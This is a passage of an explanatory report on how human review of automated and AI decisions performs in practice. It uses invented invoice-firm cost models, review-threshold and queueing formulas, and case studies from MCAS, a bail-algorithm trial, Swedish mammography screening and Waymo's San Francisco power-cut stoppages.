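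The agency attributed 72% of the reversals in the interim figures to its practice of averaging a person's wages over a whole three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. It accounts for about 4,950 reversals, and without those cases the reversal rate would have been about 20%.

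Staff who applied the agency's own rule would have agreed with the computer every time. In THERP's terms, their dependence on the computer was close to complete for this kind of error, however carefully they worked. Having staff involved also did not stop the agency from using the rule, although some may have objected or lacked the authority to change it.

A reversal does not always mean that the person was innocent, because the agency reversed wage-averaging cases when the employer did not supply weekly figures, which was often. In another 15% of reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and obtained new information. Staff could have made this kind of independent check before accusing people.

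### A response that Boeing assumed

Designers may also count on a human check that they have not tested under realistic conditions, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. Its flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS was conventional software rather than AI and relied on one sensor at a time.

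Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the unwanted movement but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it. A failed sensor can also trigger a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crews had to interpret several alarms while struggling to control the aircraft. The same fault caused the dangerous action and made the pilots less likely to correct it. An assessment that treats the machine's failure and the human response as independent will miss this connection.

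The assumption had some basis, because the day before the first crash, another crew on the same aircraft had the same problem, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. But not every crew will succeed, so an assessment needs a realistic probability of success, including under the conditions that the fault itself creates. It also can't rely on warnings alone, because people may dismiss them, as the Citigroup trader did.

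### The invoice firm with slower reviewers

The one-day detection time in the invoice example is a similar assumption. The table shows what happens to the AI-assisted firm if its approvers take longer, with everything else unchanged.

| Invented example | Loss in a bad year | Expected loss | Expected loss plus processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted, fault noticed in 1 day | $2.6 million | $640,000 | $1.04 million |
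| AI-assisted, 3 days | $6.6 million | $720,000 | $1.12 million |
| AI-assisted, 5 days | $10.6 million | $800,000 | $1.2 million |
| AI-assisted, 10 days | $20.6 million | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| Partly autonomous, 10 days | $7.7 million | $644,000 | $794,000 |

If detection takes five days, the AI-assisted firm pays about $406,000 a year more than the partly autonomous one and also loses more in a bad year. Its advantage in a bad year disappears once detection takes a little over three and a half days.

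These figures assume that approvers stop no misdirected payments until they notice the fault. If they stopped individual ones before then, the loss would fall in proportion. If they took five days to notice the fault, they would have to stop about 29% of the misdirected payments to bring the loss down to the partly autonomous firm's $7.7 million. The AI-assisted firm's average annual cost would still be about $348,000 higher.

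## Sending only some decisions to a person

An AI-assisted firm with slow approvers can spend more than a partly autonomous one and still lose more in a bad year. Reviewing fewer decisions can therefore be better, provided people see the right ones. The usual approach is to send them the decisions the AI is least certain about. This lowers the average loss, but it may do little about a systematic fault, because the AI can be confident when it is wrong.

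### The review threshold

Chow (1957) worked out when a character-recognition machine should reject a character instead of guessing. He assigned a penalty to each kind of error and to each rejection, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected total. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the 1970 version of his rule for yes-or-no decisions. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever its chance of being wrong is at least c.

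When a rejected case goes to a person, that person may also miss the error. Let p be the probability that the AI's decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, k the reviewer's catch rate and R the cost of a review:

Expected cost without review = p × L

Expected cost with review = R + (1 − k) × p × L

Review is cheaper when k × p × L > R, that is, when p > R ÷ (k × L).

Suppose that reviewing an invoice costs $5, reviewers catch 80% of errors and a routine error costs $500. The threshold for review is then an error probability of 5 ÷ (0.8 × 500) = 1.25%. In the fully automated firm, the AI makes a routine error on 0.8% of invoices, so reviewing every invoice would cost $5 per invoice and save an average of only $3.20. Review pays only if the firm can pick out the riskier invoices. If reviewers also held up 1% of correct payments, at a cost of $50 each, the threshold would rise to about 1.4%.

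The threshold should be lower where more is at stake. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case. The loss can vary in the same way, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the rejection cost to the loss. If the firm would lose the whole payment by sending it to the wrong account, the threshold is about 0.3% for a $2,000 invoice and 0.02% for a $32,000 one.

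### Calibration

The rule needs an estimate of p, which usually comes from the AI's own confidence score. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is wrong. For example, the AI should be wrong on 2% of the invoices to which it gives a 2% chance of error. The estimates needn't be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold each probability falls. A firm that always reviews the 10% of decisions the AI is least certain about only needs scores that rank the decisions correctly.

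When a probability estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold, a case is sent to a person unnecessarily or decided without one when it should have been sent. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best results when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes different thresholds for different classes of data.

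A score that is accurate on average can also be wrong for the cases that most need review. Suppose the AI gives each of 10,000 invoices a 1% chance of error, and 100 of them are wrong. If 9,000 come from established suppliers and have an error rate of 0.5%, the other 1,000, from new suppliers, must have an error rate of 5.5%. Because every invoice is scored at 1%, none reaches the 1.25% threshold for review, although each $5 review of a new supplier's invoice would save an average of $22. A lower threshold for new suppliers would correct this.

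### How much to automate

Chow also considered how to get the lowest error rate for a given share of rejections. A firm faces the same trade-off, because letting the AI handle more cases alone usually means accepting more errors.

Suppose an insurer's AI settles 100,000 small claims a year and gets 800 wrong. Its error rate is 7.8% in the 5,000 claims it is least certain about, 3% in the next 5,000, 1% in the next 10,000 and 0.2% in the remaining 80,000. The values for errors, reviews and catch rates are the same as before.

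| Share sent to people | Error rate in claims the AI settles alone | Errors left after review | Cost of errors and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80% | 800 | $400,000 |
| 5% | 0.43% | 488 | $269,000 |
| 10% | 0.29% | 368 | $234,000 |
| 20% | 0.20% | 288 | $244,000 |
| 100% | – | 160 | $580,000 |

Sending 10% costs the least of these options. The next 10,000 claims have a 1% error rate, below the 1.25% threshold, so reviewing them would cost more ($50,000) than it would save ($40,000).

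### Training a system to hand cases over

A fixed threshold is the same for every reviewer. In *learning to defer*, developers train a system to decide when to hand a case to a person, and sometimes which person, based on how well people do on similar cases.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested such a method on a public set of images that people had labelled, using three simulated experts who were each reliable on only some kinds of image. It compared the method with a simpler rule that used the AI's answer when its confidence was at least 50% and otherwise picked an expert at random. The experts the trained method consulted were substantially more accurate than those the simpler rule picked. This is good evidence that the method learned whom to ask, but weaker evidence about whether it learned when to ask, because a rule that picks experts at random is easy to beat.

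*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) points out that deferral methods typically assume human accuracy is fixed. In the paper's model, workers choose how much effort to put into checking, and a small difference in their ability to check can determine whether they do a task themselves or delegate it, or whether they check the AI's work or accept it unchecked.

The benefit of checking in this model is also proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong, so routing might make reviewers more careful. The insurer's reviewers would face an error in about one claim in 19 if they saw only the least certain 10%, compared with one in 125 if they saw every claim. The extra care could offset some of the decline in attention that repeated approvals cause, though the model doesn't test this effect.

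### Confident mistakes

In the invoice example, a software update makes the AI take account numbers from the wrong field. Those numbers may be legible, so the AI may stay just as confident. Suppose the firm sends people the 40 invoices a day that the AI is least certain about, and these are of average size. The AI still pays the other 360, and over ten days the fault costs 360 × $5,000 × 10 = $18 million, only a tenth less than under full automation. Sending people the 40 largest invoices instead, as the partly autonomous firm does, limits the loss to $7.2 million.

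Routing by confidence could still be cheaper on average. The table supposes that it halves the routine error rate, from 1.0% to 0.5%.

| Invented example, per year | Largest 10% to people | Least certain 10% to people |
|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Systematic fault, 2% of its loss | $144,000 | $360,000 |
| Processing | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| **Average cost** | **$794,000** | **$760,000** |
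| **Loss in a bad year** | **$7.7 million** | **$18.25 million** |

A firm that compared only the averages would save $34,000 a year and lose an extra $10.55 million in a bad year.

The threshold formula still works if p includes the fault. Under full automation, the fault misdirects 4,000 payments in 2% of years, which averages 80 a year, or 0.08% of all payments. If reviewers could catch 80% of the misdirected payments, review would pay for itself whenever 0.8 × 0.0008 × the invoice's value exceeded $5, which happens above about $7,800. Accounting for the fault therefore leads the firm to route by value. The firm would need to estimate the chance of a fault separately, though, because the AI's confidence scores don't reflect it. Reviewers would also need the correct account numbers from another source.

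### Other ways to choose cases

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, suggests in The Business Times (*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*) that banks choose cases for human review by their effect on customers, the amount at stake, whether anyone can reverse the action, and uncertainty. One of his examples is a large transfer to a new counterparty.

| Routing rule | What people would see in the invoice firm | Main weakness |
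|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Smudged or ambiguous invoices | Misses confident mistakes |
| Value | The largest payments | Leaves many small payments unchecked |
| Reversibility | Payments the bank cannot recall | Recoverable losses can still add up |
| Novelty | New suppliers and changed account numbers | Misses faults in familiar-looking payments, and can overwhelm reviewers |

Sending unusual decisions to a person works best against the wrong-field fault. If separate software compared each account number with the one the firm last used for that supplier, almost every payment would fail the comparison on the first morning. But if the fault instead made the system pay suppliers twice, the account numbers would all match and the comparison would miss it.

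If the firm pays all its invoices by the same kind of bank transfer, it can't use how reversible the payments are to choose which invoices to send to a person. Reversibility is more useful for deciding which steps the AI may take alone. For example, the AI could match invoices to orders and schedule payments, while a person releases the money.

A firm can combine these rules by sending a case to a person if any of them applies. Adding a small random sample of the remaining cases would give reviewers a chance to find mistakes the AI makes with high confidence on small, familiar payments, which all four rules might miss.

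### Caps on what AI may do alone

Sending high-value payments to a person protects the firm only if the AI cannot bypass that step. The payment system itself should therefore enforce the cap. Knight Capital had a $2 million account limit, but its systems did not enforce it.

A cap on each payment doesn't limit how many payments the AI can make. In the partly autonomous firm, the AI pays out $720,000 a day in small amounts. The firm could also cap the daily total at $800,000, which would stop software that paid the same invoices over and over. This cap would not stop the wrong-field fault, because that fault redirects ordinary payments without increasing the total.

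A cap on payments to unfamiliar accounts would limit the worst-case loss. If the AI could send no more than $20,000 a day to account numbers the firm had never used, a ten-day fault that sent money to such accounts would cost at most $200,000. On busy days, some genuine new suppliers would have to wait for a person to approve their payments.

Fraudsters can also get around a cap on individual payments by splitting a $32,000 invoice into 16 invoices of $2,000. A weekly cap on the total paid to each recipient would make this harder.

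### When the review queue fills up

All these rules assume that reviewers have time for the cases they receive. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for how long a case waits when cases arrive at random:

Average wait = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × average time per review

Here ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. Suppose the invoice firm's reviewers work an eight-hour day and can handle 50 cases in that time, and that c is 1. The formula treats them as one reviewer who takes a fiftieth of a day per case. With 40 cases arriving a day, the average wait is about 40 minutes. With 45, it is nearly an hour and a half, and with 49, it is almost a full day. At 50 or more, the queue grows without limit.

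The formula also shows how AI can reduce work but lengthen queues. Suppose an employee takes about ten minutes to do a task by hand, with little variation (c² = 0.1). Reviewing an AI's draft takes three minutes, but 5% of drafts contain a mistake that the employee misses and later spends two hours fixing. The average time per task falls to nine minutes. But if tasks arrive fast enough to keep the employee busy 80% of the time when working by hand, the average wait rises from 22 minutes to about 109, because other tasks wait behind the two-hour repairs.

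A systematic fault can fill the queue much faster. Suppose a novelty rule sends all 400 of each day's invoices to reviewers who can handle 50 a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposed design for institutions that review AI output, calculates each period's backlog as the previous backlog plus new work minus capacity, with a minimum of zero. The firm's queue would therefore grow by 350 invoices a day and reach 3,500 after ten days. If 40 new cases a day arrived after the repair, the reviewers would need 350 working days to clear it. The firm would do much better to stop the software when the queue suddenly grows, repair the fault, and then reprocess the held invoices.

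Some designs instead relieve a full queue by letting the AI decide more cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that accepts a higher error rate when it would otherwise send reviewers more cases than they can handle. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when many cases are waiting, it is also rational for reviewers to check fewer of them and to check those less thoroughly, because time spent on one delays all the others.

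Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study a system whose reliability can deteriorate over time. In their model, the best review threshold rises as the queue grows and falls as the AI becomes less reliable. With the earlier figures, if each review also delayed other cases at a cost of $10, the threshold would rise from 1.25% to 3.75%. If every case were also three times as likely to be wrong as its score indicated, the threshold would return to 1.25%. Review is therefore needed most when reviewers have the least time for it. Wang and Rachev find that, past a certain point, no policy can maintain safety without an endlessly growing queue.

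Their model assumes that deterioration increases the risk most in cases that were already uncertain. This may be reasonable for gradual changes, but it leaves out faults like the wrong-field one. There, automatically raising the threshold to shorten the queue would release misdirected payments. Holding the excess cases is safer where a delay does less harm than a wrong action, as with most invoices, but it would be a poor choice for card payments, which cannot wait for a person.

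### What review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) attributes 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of an AI banking customer-service agent to human oversight, and another 20 to 25 per cent to tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Pan repeats the oversight figure and credits it to McKinsey.

Pan repeats the figure accurately, but readers could mistake it for a share of all running costs. It excludes fixed costs, which for McKinsey include computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. If fixed costs made up half of the total, oversight would account for about 36 per cent of it. The article gives no sample or method, so the figure is better treated as a consultancy's estimate than as a measurement. McKinsey also expects experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's runs, but that estimate is for signing up new bank customers.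 We can't infer from it what share of cases people review in the work behind the 70 to 75 per cent figure.

In the invoice example, processing costs $50,000 a year under full automation and $150,000 under partial autonomy. If the extra $100,000 is all spent on people, they account for two-thirds of the processing cost while handling a tenth of the invoices. That is $10 for each invoice they handle, twice the cost assumed in the threshold calculation, and would raise the threshold to 2.5%.

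### A protocol for what not to automate

A firm has to decide whether to automate a task at all before it chooses which cases to send to people. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a protocol for this decision, developed at the AI Lab of the bank Santander. The protocol scores a role from 0 to 1 on each of four risks and applies a series of tests, stopping at the first failure.

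| Test | Requirement | Result if the role fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | At least 15% | People keep the role |
| Loss of expertise that is hard to write down | Below 0.70 | People keep the role |
| Loss of resilience | Below 0.70 | People keep the role |
| Exposure to regulation | Below 0.70 | AI acts and a person supervises |
| Loss of trust | Below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
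| Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | AI acts and a person supervises |

The resilience test can protect against rare losses that a comparison of average costs would miss. In one of the paper's invented examples, automating the first response to failures in live computer systems would save 50%. But the role scores 0.82 for loss of resilience because there is no manual fallback, the firm can tolerate only an hour of downtime, and five automated systems depend on the role. The protocol therefore leaves the role to people.

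Invoice data entry, another of the examples, has an average risk of 0.10, so the protocol recommends automating it. None of the scores measures how much money a role can move or how long a fault could continue. The closest input is the impact of an error, which an assessor rates from low to critical. Changing that rating from low to critical for invoice entry would raise the average only from 0.10 to 0.15 under the paper's formulas. Entering data is less dangerous than releasing payments, but a wrong account number could still misdirect the money.

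The weights come from a consensus among the lab's own experts. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have no validation results yet and haven't measured whether two assessors would score the same role alike. They report that in the three examples where a role fails a test, the threshold could rise by at least 14% without changing the outcome. Those results therefore don't depend on the exact threshold, but the scores may still not measure the right risks.

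The protocol also warns when automated tasks take up at least 80% of the working time in a process, unless a regulator requires human involvement somewhere in that process. But a legal requirement doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. A required reviewer who approved everything could cancel the warning, while the warning would remain if a firm had voluntarily added an effective check. For payments, a firm could add its own test by estimating the most a fault could cost before anyone stopped it. If it couldn't afford that loss, it would not let AI act alone without a cap.

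## Measuring average performance

Santander's protocol uses scores that experts assigned by consensus, and many of the error rates and catch rates in earlier examples were assumptions. An organisation can replace some of these scores and rates with measurements by comparing people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on the same kind of case. This is difficult mainly because the organisation often sees only the outcome of the decision it took, not what would have happened had it decided differently.

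### Outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of the 700 (5%) default. The lender doesn't know how many of the 300 people it refused would have repaid. It can't assume that they would have defaulted at the same rate, because its staff had reasons for refusing them. It also can't fully test a new AI system on these old cases, because it has no repayment records for people the AI would have approved but the staff refused. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

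Invoices are easier, because an auditor can usually find out later whether the firm should have paid. The invoice firm could hide the AI's recommendation from its staff on a random half of invoices and then audit both halves. With the invented error rates of 2.0% for people alone and 1.2% for people with AI, about 3,900 invoices in each half would give the firm an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The test would take about 19 working days. The audit would also show how often the AI's recommendations were right, which gives an error rate for AI alone. But the chance of a systematic fault starting in those 19 days is about 0.15%, so the test would almost certainly not include one.

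### Hiding the recommendation at random

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how to compare the three arrangements even when some outcomes remain unknown. An algorithm recommends a decision in every case, but the person deciding sees the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. The person always makes the final decision, so the design can be used where the law doesn't allow an algorithm to decide alone.

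They applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge either released the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demanded cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) used the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they would miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Another formula turned these scores into a recommendation. This fixed scoring system is much simpler than a modern AI model.

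A judge can err by releasing someone who then misbehaves, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Only the first error is observable. Randomisation gets around this problem, as an invented example shows.

| Invented example | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released and behaved | 560 | 570 |
| Released and misbehaved | 140 | 110 |
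| Cash bail, outcome on release unknown | 300 | 320 |

Wrong releases fall by 30. Because cases were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number, N, of people who would behave if released. The judges demanded cash bail unnecessarily from N − 560 people in the first group and N − 570 in the second, so these unnecessary demands fall by 10, whatever N is. In total, the recommendation prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases.

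The two errors may not be equally bad. If an unnecessary demand for cash bail costs w times as much as a wrong release, then:

Change in loss = change in wrong releases − w × change in correct releases

### Estimating how the algorithm would do alone

The algorithm didn't decide any cases in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues had its recommendation for every case. When the judge and the algorithm agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in their average performance. The table shows the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the recommendation.

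| | PSA recommended release | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 510 | 195 |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The person's later behaviour shows whether the judge or the PSA was right in the 195 cases where only the judge favoured release, but the answer is unknown in the 89 cases where only the PSA did. The method therefore gives a range, from the result if the PSA was right in all 89 cases to the result if it was wrong in all of them.

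For example, suppose 10 of the 195 people committed a new violent crime, about the same rate as in the whole trial (5%). The PSA would have been right about those 10 and wrong about the other 185, so it would have made 175 more errors than the judge. The 89 unknown cases could raise or lower this figure by up to 89, so the PSA alone would have made between 86 and 264 more errors than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges further using outcomes from the other half of the trial.

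The method depends on several assumptions:

- Chance decides which cases come with a recommendation, and every case could have gone either way.
- The recommendation affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. This would fail if a judge told people their risk scores and they behaved differently as a result.
- A recommendation in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible.
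- The cases are independent draws from the same population.

The last assumption is reasonable for estimating an average, but it rules out systematic faults.

### What the bail trial found

The data covered 1,891 cases. Judges who didn't see the recommendation made a different decision from it about 30% of the time. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change how often the judges were wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments also gives little reason to expect people working with AI to outperform whichever of the two does better alone.

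The PSA alone would have demanded unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did, while the difference in wrong releases was generally not significant. The PSA's overall error rate was significantly higher than the judges' when the outcome was a new violent crime. The paper's introduction also reports a significant difference for missed court dates, but its later analysis favours the judges on that outcome only if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is given at least 1.63 times the weight of a wrong release. The result is therefore unclear if the two errors are weighted equally. The PSA did not perform better than the judges on any outcome, for any ratio of these weights between 0.01 and 100.

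Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked Llama 3, an openly available language model from 2024, to decide the same cases. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judges and made more errors. This result is poor evidence about current models, especially since the study tested only one prompt. But it shows that researchers can compare other systems with the same judges after one trial, without running a new one.

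The results come from one county and about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. The definition of an error is also incomplete. If someone would commit a crime with or without cash bail, the method counts requiring bail as correct, even though bail would not prevent the crime.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers can observe some hidden outcomes by waiting. Radiologists don't order a biopsy for a woman whose mammogram looks normal, so they can't know that day whether they missed a cancer. But some missed cancers become apparent before the next screening. Doctors call these *interval cancers*, and they were the main outcome of the MASAI trial in Sweden. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

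Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

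The interval cancer rates in the table come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the sensitivity and specificity come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading*. The other figures come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

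| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading work | – | 44% less |

Some reports give 5.1 and 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women instead. Those figures come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference was not yet statistically significant.

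The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was *non-inferior*, meaning that its interval cancer rate was not worse by more than a preset margin. AI-supported reading met this standard. AusDoc's headline overstates the evidence, because the 12% reduction was not statistically significant. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

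The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is hard to interpret. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped these women, or some of the cancers may never have caused harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would be stronger evidence, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in those rounds.

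MASAI can't show how AI would perform alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also can't separate the effect of highlighting suspicious areas from the effect of deciding which mammograms needed two readers. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* doesn't list deaths among the outcomes.

The results also apply to only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with a newer one on past mammograms. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. The newer version seems better, but an update can also change which women get a second reader. If a faulty update gave low scores to every image from one make of scanner, every woman scanned on that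 make would lose her second reader at once, and a trial of an earlier version could not have revealed the fault.

### Waymo's crash rates

Nobody randomly assigns car journeys to people or software, so researchers have to compare crash rates on similar roads. Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several US cities, and the table gives its figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

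| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

In the last row, Waymo had about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and the human rates come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo weights the human rates toward the places where its taxis drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

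The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's current figures cover almost five times that distance, but they are the company's own. Waymo says they follow the methods of its published papers, and it publishes the data behind them, so anyone can check much of the calculation.

Waymo also answers the objection that the human rate may be wrong because it is corrected for crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and still shows an 82% difference, so Waymo's advantage doesn't depend on the correction.

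A more serious objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car would want a different comparison. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current traffic, and that no suitable public data exist for taxi drivers. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its taxis had 90% fewer injury claims than recent cars with human drivers. That study was still under peer review when Waymo described it, and limiting the comparison to newer cars doesn't exclude drunk drivers. Still, careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's, so the benchmark's mix of drivers and cars seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

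Waymo's taxis also travel empty between passengers, so there are fewer people to injure. The company points out that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash and that airbags deploy whether or not a car is empty. This seems a good reply for the airbag figures, but empty cars probably explain some of the difference in injuries. Because data are limited, the comparison also excludes motorways, does not adjust for the time of day, and covers cities with little snow.

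Even a perfect benchmark would leave three gaps. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. It also combines results from many software versions, so the average can't show whether the next update will be as safe. Finally, a crash rate leaves out harm that happens without a crash.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis were meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some taxis added to the congestion.

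Waymo later disclosed that 829 of its taxis had been operating in the affected area and that they had stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or about twice per taxi on average. The city describes the consequences in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator. A stopped taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. Up to 64 of the stoppages ended only when someone came to move the taxi. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, seems to have confused stoppages with taxis when it wrote that more than 1,500 taxis stalled.

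A human check made this failure worse. Waymo's partly autonomous arrangement works if the taxis usually need help at different times. If each of the 829 taxis needed one minute of help every two hours, seven workers would be busy on average. If a power cut made each taxi need a minute of help every ten minutes, Waymo would need 83 workers, and a team of 20 would fall further behind every minute. These rates and the team size are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each taxi.

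In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests other possible causes, including lost mobile connections and a poor system for deciding which requests to answer first. He also notes that some taxis blocked others, so workers may have had to free them in a particular order. Smith presents these explanations as speculation, and Waymo has confirmed only the backlog of requests.

Stopping the system did not end the problem either. A taxi that stops in a traffic lane is itself a hazard, unlike a held invoice. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm.

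Almost none of this would appear in a crash rate. The rate would include a crash in which another car hit a stopped taxi, but not harm to a patient whose ambulance was delayed without a crash. Dividing 1,593 stoppages by 271.3 million miles gives about six per million miles, but this figure doesn't show how many happened in the same city on the same day. A city planning for an earthquake would learn more from the largest number of taxis stopped at once and how long they blocked each road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the same concern about hundreds of stopped taxis in a disaster.

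The city acknowledges it can't fully separate the taxis' effects from those of the power cut. Human drivers were also stuck in traffic, and most of the day's extra emergency calls did not involve taxis. But the city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that taxis can cross dark junctions without asking for help. This should prevent another backlog, but it also removes a check and lets one message affect every taxi. So far, Waymo's taxis have had 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts. If a faulty message or update caused a serious crash in one in 15 of the 829 taxis that were in the area on the day of the outage, it would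 cancel that benefit.

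## Estimating losses too rare to have been seen

A firm can measure its routine errors in a few weeks, but it may never have had a systematic fault. Often its main evidence about the chance of one is how long it has gone without one. Suppose the invoice firm automates fully and has no fault for ten years. The probability of this is 82% if the yearly chance of a fault is 2%, and 35% if the yearly chance is 10%, so ten years without a fault is only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

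### What a clean record proves

Statisticians describe such a record with an upper bound, the highest yearly chance of a fault that the record does not rule out. At the usual 95% confidence level, this is the chance p that would give n years without a fault a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* uses the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm in question. For ten years without a loss, the formula gives an upper bound of about 26%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% confidence level means a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time if the true chance were above the bound. This is different from a 95% probability that the true chance is below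 26%.

Under full automation, a 2% chance of a fault gives an expected loss of $0.8 million a year, and a 26% chance gives $5.6 million. Ten years without a fault don't rule out either figure, and the firm would need 149 such years to show that the chance is below 2%.

For longer records, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit on the rate and is a poor estimate of the rate itself. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require it for side effects that no patient had in a trial, and warns that it can make these side effects look more common than they are.

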